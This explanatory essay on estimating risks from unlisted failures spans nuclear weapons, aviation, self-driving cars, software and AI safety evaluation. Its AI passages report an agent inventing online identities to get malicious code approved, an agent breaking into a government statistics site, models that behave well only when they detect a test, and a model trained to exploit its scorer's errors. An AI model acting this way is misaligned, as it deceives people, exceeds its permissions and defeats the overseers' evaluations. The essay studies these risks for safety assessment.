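The large developers publish frameworks that name the catastrophic risks they test for. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring that a risk be measurable is sensible for a company that has to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a similar requirement led American war planners to leave out fire. The framework also lists risks that need more research before OpenAI can track them, including the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, had also promised a continuing search for "unknown-unknowns".

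The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to assess four risks in the most powerful models: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Making this search a requirement is better than just adding "anything else" to the list of risks, but a regulator can check whether a company tested for the four named risks far more easily than whether it searched well for others.

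Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further than most in arguing about what the company may have missed. It covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the part on misalignment, Anthropic argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in its models, based on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately harmful training, how it trained these particular models, and its test results. A separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", takes up about two pages.

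In Anthropic's argument, "unknown" misalignment means a listed failure mode that might be present without anyone having detected it. A kind of harm missing from the analysis would fall under the claim about threat modelling. The four reasons may also be less independent than they look, as with the safety systems at Browns Ferry. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, this habit could make the evidence from both earlier models and the latest tests unreliable. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations.

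### METR's review

METR had already raised the problem in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests were. The tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that turned up elsewhere, which suggested that they might have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about common failures but little evidence about rare ones.

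The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's response in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

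The doubt about detection is more serious than a disagreement over the number, because a method that would give a result of "low" whether or not the risk was low provides no evidence either way. The doubt also means that METR's agreement will not hold for long, because limited capability is the part of the argument that changes fastest. The review was "relatively lightweight", and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

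### Harder and easier than weapons effects

General-purpose models, like self-driving car software, have no full specification, which makes their failures harder to anticipate. Developers publish documents about how their models should behave, but words like "helpful" are too vague to test precisely.

Models are also changing quickly, which makes them harder to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). At that speed, tests soon become too easy to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Early warning thresholds also give little warning if nobody can tell when a model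 crosses them. In November, METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds by July, though it still considered the risk of catastrophe low.

AI researchers can also repeat their tests many times, which weapons scientists could not. Longmire had two good recordings of the high-altitude pulse and no prospect of another. AAP reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a single challenge 122 times and saw 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over ten of the runs. In the worst of these, an agent invented online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. At that rate, a tester who stopped after one run would have had about a 92 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

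Every copy of a model has the same weights, so researchers can change one word of the instructions and run the same system again. Betley's controls depended on this, whereas no one could have repeated the Starfish Prime nuclear test without the Earth's magnetic field. But a fault in one copy is also present in every identical copy, as it was in Cruise's cars.

Researchers can also look inside a model. The OpenAI team that studied emergent misalignment found that the internal pattern behind it sometimes strengthened before the model's answers showed anything wrong. A monitor could watch for this pattern, but only because the team had already seen the failure and traced it to the pattern.

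Searching old records is also limited by what the developer knows to look for. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company came across the fourth case only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. No weapons laboratory ever had records on that scale, but the search still began with signs of internet access because Anthropic already knew that was what had gone wrong.

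## Can the chance of an unlisted failure be estimated?

A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the frequencies of listed accidents to get F, but the true frequency is F + u, where u is the combined frequency of accidents nobody listed. Analysts cannot calculate u directly because they do not know which accidents it includes, but they can sometimes estimate it, or set an upper limit on F + u, from indirect evidence. Four methods rely respectively on how often safety arguments turn out to be wrong, how long a system has run without failing, how many kinds of incident have happened only once, and how far similar projects underestimated their risks.

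### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the bar means "given". In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe:

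P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

There is some evidence about the size of P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but a statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although a mistake can kill. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

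They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Here T means that the underlying theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the bomb's designers understood nuclear reactions in general but left out one that mattered. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its heat loss, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity supplies additional heat.

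The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had about 30 steps and put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2×10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. Nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived, which weakens that evidence. When they corrected for this, they got a limit below 10⁻¹² per year.

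So the danger was still tiny even though the argument was flawed, which is why P(X | not A) is the hardest number to choose. If it were one in a million in the first example, instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about 2×10⁻⁹ and the report's figure would be nearly right. Retraction rates don't help in choosing it, because they show how often papers contain serious errors but not how often their conclusions are false. An analyst could start from the risk a sensible person would have assigned without the argument, but for a new technology that risk is mostly a guess.

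Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error in an estimate of one in a billion nearly always raises it, because there is almost no room below it. This is their answer to the objection that extra uncertainty might just as well lower the risk. They also argue that their reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though no argument for its safety is perfect. They reason that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, and that not dropping it is equally likely to cause a disaster.

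A second argument reduces the problem if it can hold when the first fails. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons to think they would not be dangerous. Any such holes should evaporate. If they did not, they would have to shed their electric charge to be dangerous, which they should be unable to do. If that was also wrong, the survival of certain dense stars ruled out any hole that could consume the Earth quickly. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But arguments by the same physicists may share a mistake, as the safety systems at Browns Ferry shared a cable tray, and would then not be independent.

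### The rule of three

Testing a whole system avoids the need for a list, since a crash shows up in the record whether or not anyone had thought of its cause. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as their upper limit the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

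After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out what this means for self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its cars are no worse, a company would need

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If there were some deaths, and the company wanted to measure a rate of this size to within 20 per cent, it would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

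A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. If 100,000 people each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already decided that they are safe enough to sell. It will also change the software many times in 14 years, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Testing known scenarios could reduce the mileage needed, although *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown scenarios may cost too much if surprises have a heavy tail.

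### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation standards are stricter, commonly requiring fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini defend this as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But to show that a system meets the requirement, by the rule of three, a single copy would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement excluded software faults.

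In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered testing many copies of a system at once, but this would still take too long. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

They could instead extrapolate from debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs. But each bug appears more rarely than the last, so the programmers would need hundreds of thousands of years to find the 23rd.

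Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team. A modest test could easily miss shared failures. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no shared failure.

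Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record should do to someone's beliefs. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will last a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An engineer who wants to claim a million hours after such a short test must have more or less believed the claim before the test. The developer's past success is a weak basis for that belief, because if all n earlier products succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is only 92 per cent after ten products.

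Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that engineers can now simulate very long tests. Engineers must then consider whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are easier to assess than a national air traffic network.

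### When an AI test finds nothing

The same arithmetic applies to AI, where test results of zero are easy to misread. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that a method of evaluating AI systems produced no false alarms in a check of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate. (The rule of three, an approximation, would give 15 per cent.) The paper adds that the limit does not cover kinds of component missing from the sample.

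Developers do not always publish enough for outsiders to do this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected claims by AI companies of zero or near-zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can simply be used as n, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent samples of everything a model might do. A "0%" reported without any counts is worse, because it could be a rounded figure. The paper chose its examples by a fixed rule and does not show how common such reporting is.

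Some harms are too rare for any practical test to detect reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, below a certain rate of harm, finding no harm in a limited number of independent trials cannot be informative evidence of safety. For example, a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests would pass 10,000 random tests 99 per cent of the time, almost as often as a harmless model. Over a billion requests, it would give about a thousand dangerous answers. Testers can learn more by also counting borderline answers, which are more common.

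The choice of formula also matters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems for regulators with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray by chance. With no failures in n tests, it gives an upper limit of

√(3 / 2n)

at 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 tests this is about 1.2 per cent, or 40 times the limit from the rule of three. The paper concedes that such caution could make developers retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

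*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from each test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a particular harmful behaviour. The researchers use the highest values in a small sample to forecast how the risk will grow as the model handles more requests. This can warn developers before the behaviour has appeared in normal use. The forecast depends on future prompts resembling past ones, and somebody has to choose the behaviour to measure.

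That last condition makes testing much less useful for unlisted failures. A car crash is obvious even if nobody predicted its cause, but an automatic scorer looking for weapons advice will miss other kinds of harm. A record of zero failures therefore puts an upper limit only on the chance of failures that the scorer could recognise.

### Kinds of failure seen only once

A log of past incidents can give an estimate of how often new kinds will appear. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If a log contains N events, and N₁ of them are the only one of their kind, then

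P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a robotaxi company has recorded 400 incidents and sorted them into 70 kinds, of which 32 have happened exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 32/400, or 8 per cent. If the company expects 50 incidents next year, it should expect about four of them to be of kinds it has not yet recorded.

We can see why this works by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether the other 399 include one of the same kind. For 32 incidents they do not, so those incidents would have been surprises.

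A manufacturer could use this method on its own data to tell which of the two cases in Koopman's argument about rare surprises on the road applies. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, each seen about ten times, almost none would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. If there were 100,000 very rare kinds, nearly every surprise in the log would be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would be about 99 per cent.

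But the manufacturer in Koopman's example fixes each problem as soon as it appears, so every kind would appear only once. The formula would then give 100 per cent even for a car with hardly any faults left. To use the method properly, the company would have to keep testing the old software, perhaps in simulation, and count the repeats.

The result also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If an analyst at Thule had filed the moon under "echoes from natural objects", along with meteors and the aurora, it would not have counted as new. The estimate does not account for severity either, so an 8 per cent chance of something new could mean an odd parking fault or a pedestrian trapped under the car.

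Small logs give uncertain answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 400 incidents and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 26 percentage points, so the 8 per cent could in principle be anything from 0 to 34 per cent. With 40,000 incidents, the margin is 2.5 points. The error is usually smaller than this worst case, but the estimate clearly suits large collections of minor events better than a short list of disasters.

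*Why Language Models Hallucinate* adapts the method to facts in a model's training data and allows for cases where the right response is to decline to answer. Software testers use the method in a similar way. In 2018 Marcel Böhme proposed treating the search for bugs like a biologist's search for new species, and *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) builds on this line of work.

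The method could also replace some guesses with data. Gansch and Adee built a small model of a self-driving car's vision in which 60 per cent of objects are cars, 30 per cent are pedestrians and 10 per cent are "unknown". They assume that the software reports nothing for 70 per cent of the unknown objects, so in 7 per cent of encounters the car would meet something unlisted and not report it. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, but a carmaker with a large sample of real objects could estimate it from the share of objects whose type appears only once in the sample.

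### Adding a margin for the unknown

NASA requires suppliers to keep reserves of money, time and mass, because projects usually need more of each than planned. Benjamin and colleagues propose the same for risk. If m is the expected ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk, a new system should satisfy

known risk × (1 + m) ≤ highest acceptable risk

If NASA will accept a 1-in-100 chance of losing the crew and m is 4, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 500. A spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 200 would pass if no margin were applied, but its estimated total risk would be 1 in 40.

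They take the ratios from the early flights of rockets and the Space Shuttle, with support from reactors and other equipment.

| Ratio m | Kind of project | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Mature rockets and the Shuttle |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta |
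| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least as important as safety; or new technology under significant time pressure, but with safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle with its later improvements |
| About 4 | New technology under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The Shuttle's first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology well beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

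They use a ratio instead of a fixed amount because work on known risks often reduces unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. A repair that only reduced foam damage would have lowered the known risk but not the unknown risk, so the ratio of unknown to known risk would have risen.

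Cost estimates were too low by similar factors. Adjusted for inflation, the Apollo programme cost about 3 times its first estimate, the Hubble telescope 3.3 times and the Shuttle 4.6 times. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that optimism and time pressure affect both cost and safety estimates. But managers can see an overspend while a project is under way, whereas they may not discover that a new system's risk estimate is too low until an accident happens.

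Every row of the table except the first depends mainly on one or two programmes, so the ratios are rough. Someone also has to choose the row, and few managers will admit that their schedule matters more than safety. A rough margin is still better than none, because leaving it out amounts to choosing m = 0, which in the table applies only to systems with a long record.

The ratios apply only when analysts have fully assessed the known risks. They can't be applied to Anthropic's and METR's descriptions of the risk of catastrophe from current models, which use words such as "low" and so provide no number to multiply. With a numerical estimate, AI developers might belong near the bottom of the table, because they are building new technology in a race with competitors.

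### Changed conditions, attackers and nuclear war

Estimates based on failure-free tests, incident logs and margins from similar systems all assume that the future will resemble the record. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Waymo's cars had coped with small power cuts, but that record did not show what would happen when thousands of traffic lights went dark together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives limits on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, but warns that these limits depend on assumptions audits do not test. Changing those assumptions may substantially change the number of attempts that can be certified.

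An attacker changes the conditions on purpose. Suppose a program mishandles one input in a trillion. A million random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and if they all pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. An attacker who discovers the input can use it every time, so the failure rate under attack is close to 100 per cent however rare the input is. Most of the twelve AI defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked failed in a similar way.

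A model that recognises tests could invalidate the statistics in a similar way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers it is being tested. Combining many kinds of test then helps much less than it seems to, because the tests together cannot reveal more than that one strategy does.

No two countries have fought each other with nuclear weapons, so n is zero and the rule of three gives no limit on how often warning systems, power grids or command networks would fail in such a war. Crises offer a little evidence. Suppose historians agreed on ten that had seriously tested the command systems, none of which led to an accidental launch. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of an accidental launch per crisis would still be 26 per cent. The formula for successive products would put the chance in the next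 crisis at one in twelve. Both figures assume that the crises were alike and independent, although weapons, computers and people have changed.

A log of peacetime false alarms could help analysts estimate the chance of an unlisted failure only in peacetime. It might include the alarms caused by the moon, the simulated attack of 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980, and with enough entries analysts could estimate how often to expect a new cause. In a crisis, however, each side's forces react to the other's alerts, so a false alarm can set off events that never follow one in peacetime. There is also no similar system with a wartime record from which to derive a margin for unlisted failures.

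The formula for flawed arguments can still be used without any record, but its inputs would be guesses. It is most useful for rejecting extreme claims. If someone calculated that the chance of accidental nuclear war was one in a billion per year, a critic could doubt the figure without identifying a missing failure mode. Suppose there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation had left out something important, and the yearly risk of war in that case were one in a hundred. That alone would raise the overall estimate to about one in 100,000 per year, ten thousand times the calculated figure.

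## What protects a system against failures nobody has listed?

Engineers cannot design a specific defence against a failure they have not thought of, but some general measures still help. Structured analysis and outside review can find failures missing from the list. Realistic tests, gradual release and reports of odd events can reveal others while the damage is still small. Containment, separation and shutdown can limit the harm even if nobody foresaw the cause.

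### Lengthening the list

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works back from a harm to its causes, instead of starting from parts that might break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission, and the dangerous states of the whole system that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a person or computer gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, they ask when giving or withholding it would be dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons a dangerous command might be given or a needed one withheld, including false feedback and mistaken requirements.

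The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 shows the kind of failure the method is meant to find. The lander's computer had to shut off the engines at touchdown, when sensors in the legs would register the ground. But unfolding the legs during the descent could also trigger the sensors, and the computer probably shut off the engines 40 metres up, although no part had broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies the method to such a lander. The dangerous command is to shut off the engines in the air, so the analyst asks what could make the computer wrongly register a landing. This leads to the sensors and then to the movement of the legs as they unfold.

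Leveson and Thomas, who teach STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. But one of their own examples suggests a limit. A car rental company in Washington State fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars being carried on local ferries, and tow trucks had to pull them ashore. An analyst using STPA would have asked when disabling a car could cause trouble, but would still have had to think of ferries to find this problem.

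Reviewers from outside a project may raise problems that its members miss or keep to themselves. Leong and colleagues imagine a safety meeting at which a junior engineer suspects that a test pilot will have too many tasks at once, but stays quiet because the engineer is not sure that this matters.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reviewers could find a fault without knowing what it was. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but a fourth that could only question the model did not. The result is encouraging, although all the teams knew there was something to find. It also suggests that an outside review is of little use if the developer withholds access.

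ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or harmless, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

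They can do this partly without identifying the unknown scenarios. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions among human drivers:

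B = M / A

M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions. The brake must not misfire more than once in B kilometres. By the rule of three, a manufacturer could show this with 95 per cent confidence by driving about 3B kilometres without a misfire from any cause.

The test covers unlisted causes, but somebody still has to list the kinds of dangerous behaviour, and the manufacturer must repeat the test for each one. For more highly automated cars, the test distances become impractically long. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for shortening the tests and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads. The standard also requires manufacturers to keep monitoring cars after release, partly to check whether the original risk estimate was right. It excludes cyberattacks, which a separate standard covers.

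### Finding gaps before they do much harm

A realistic test can expose a problem that nobody was looking for, but only if it reproduces the conditions that cause the problem. Engineers tested the Mars Polar Lander as a complete system, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signals did not appear. The engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

Testers can also break things on purpose. Netflix has long run a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that survive the loss of any server for any reason. Nobody can test a nuclear reactor that way. Even where such testing is possible, how a part fails matters as well as whether it fails. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched up without warning because of a faulty accelerometer. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009)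 reports that the designers had assumed a failed accelerometer would put out zero volts, but this one put out a high voltage.

Staged release means giving a product to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. If the company had started with 1 per cent of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike introduced staged updates afterwards.

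That fault appeared at once. A fault that appears once in a million days of use has about a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden while 10,000 people use a product for ten days. Staged release therefore usually catches common failures but often misses rare or slow ones. It also requires a way to withdraw the release. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

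Many accidents follow smaller events that somebody noticed. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which anyone in American aviation can report such events, and the regulator normally waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations.

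Reports help only if somebody investigates them. In the summer of 1966, workers at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, measured coolant temperatures up to nearly 50 per cent higher at some fuel assemblies than at others. They moved the assemblies around to see whether that would help, but nobody studied the cause until two assemblies partly melted in October, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. The main objection to investigating every anomaly is cost, since most have dull explanations, but the readings at Fermi 1 were strong candidates because they were large, they recurred, and they concerned the cooling of the core.

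Governments now require some reporting from AI developers. A developer that signs the European Union's code of practice must report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. After OpenAI recorded its agent's break-in at the Medicare statistics site, it took about four weeks to tell the Australian government. Such a deadline would have shortened that delay, but not the earlier weeks when nobody had noticed the break-in.

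### Limiting the harm

A safety margin protects against several mistakes at once. If engineers make a beam 50 per cent stronger than their calculations require, it can survive a heavier load, weaker steel or an error in the calculations. The margin does not protect against a different kind of harm, such as fire.

Containment protects against a wider range of failures. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but only some 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped from the plant. Chernobyl, which had no comparable containment building, released nearly 50 million curies. The Chernobyl accident was far more violent, so containment does not explain the whole difference. But the containment building at Three Mile Island worked even though its designers had not foreseen that sequence of faults.

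Physical separation keeps one event from destroying several components. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. Downer reports that the industry had considered losing all three impossible and had not trained pilots for it. Airliner designers keep the computers for films and music separate from those that fly the aircraft. But "separate" is open to interpretation. American and European regulators had identically worded rules about wiring but interpreted them differently, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring of the 747-400 late in its certification.

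Shutting down is a good response to an unforeseen failure when stopping is safe. On part of the Swedish railways, two different programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. ISO defines a similar "minimal risk condition" for a car that cannot complete its trip. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car can stop in the wrong way. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. A person cannot always take over either. Rueß and Burton point out that an emergency brake has to act faster than a human can.

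Organisations can also depend less on any one system. Apple and Linux computers kept working during the CrowdStrike failure, so a hospital that used some of them alongside Windows computers could have kept part of its service going. It would have had to pay for the extra maintenance all year, though.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Back-ups work best when they fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) shows how far separately written programs can fall short of this independence.

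Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 versions of a program to decide from radar echoes whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor. Each version passed 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight versions failed on the same input. Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in reasoning. For example, the programs had to recognise when three echoes lay in a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved students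 from both universities, so shared teachers alone cannot explain them.

Knight and Leveson tested student-written versions of one small program and concluded only that calculations assuming independent failures could overstate reliability, not that voting among versions was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same data to calculate how much voting would have helped. The average version failed 698 times in a million tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about once.

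In a second experiment, the improvement ranged from about 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensors the testers had disabled. Littlewood and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can predict the gain, or be sure that three ordinary versions are better value than one very good one. Language models have since made extra versions much cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than the students' versions did.

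A more basic weakness of voting is that programs written to the same specification can all mishandle a hazard it omits. All 27 versions followed one specification. If it had omitted echoes from the moon, every program could have mistaken them for missiles, and voting would not have caught the error.

### Can a back-up make things worse?

Scott Sagan, who had studied accidents in the American nuclear arsenal, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. First, extra guards may bring a common weakness with them. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a traitor, ten guards include at least one about 1 per cent of the time, and a hundred guards almost 10 per cent. Second, people do less when they expect others to do the work. Third, managers who feel protected may take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation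 of these effects in *How a System Backfires* supported two of the three. It shows that the argument is coherent, but not how often real sites have this problem.

Machines can have the same problem without any human weakness. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

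(1 − 0.99²) + 0.09² ≈ 2.8 per cent

where the first part is the chance of an explosion and the second is the chance that both engines fail quietly. With four engines, it is

(1 − 0.99⁴) + 0.09⁴ ≈ 3.9 per cent

The extra engines almost eliminate the danger of losing all power, but they nearly double the danger of an explosion. Real engines are far more reliable than these, but Boeing made the same kind of argument for giving its 777 only two engines.

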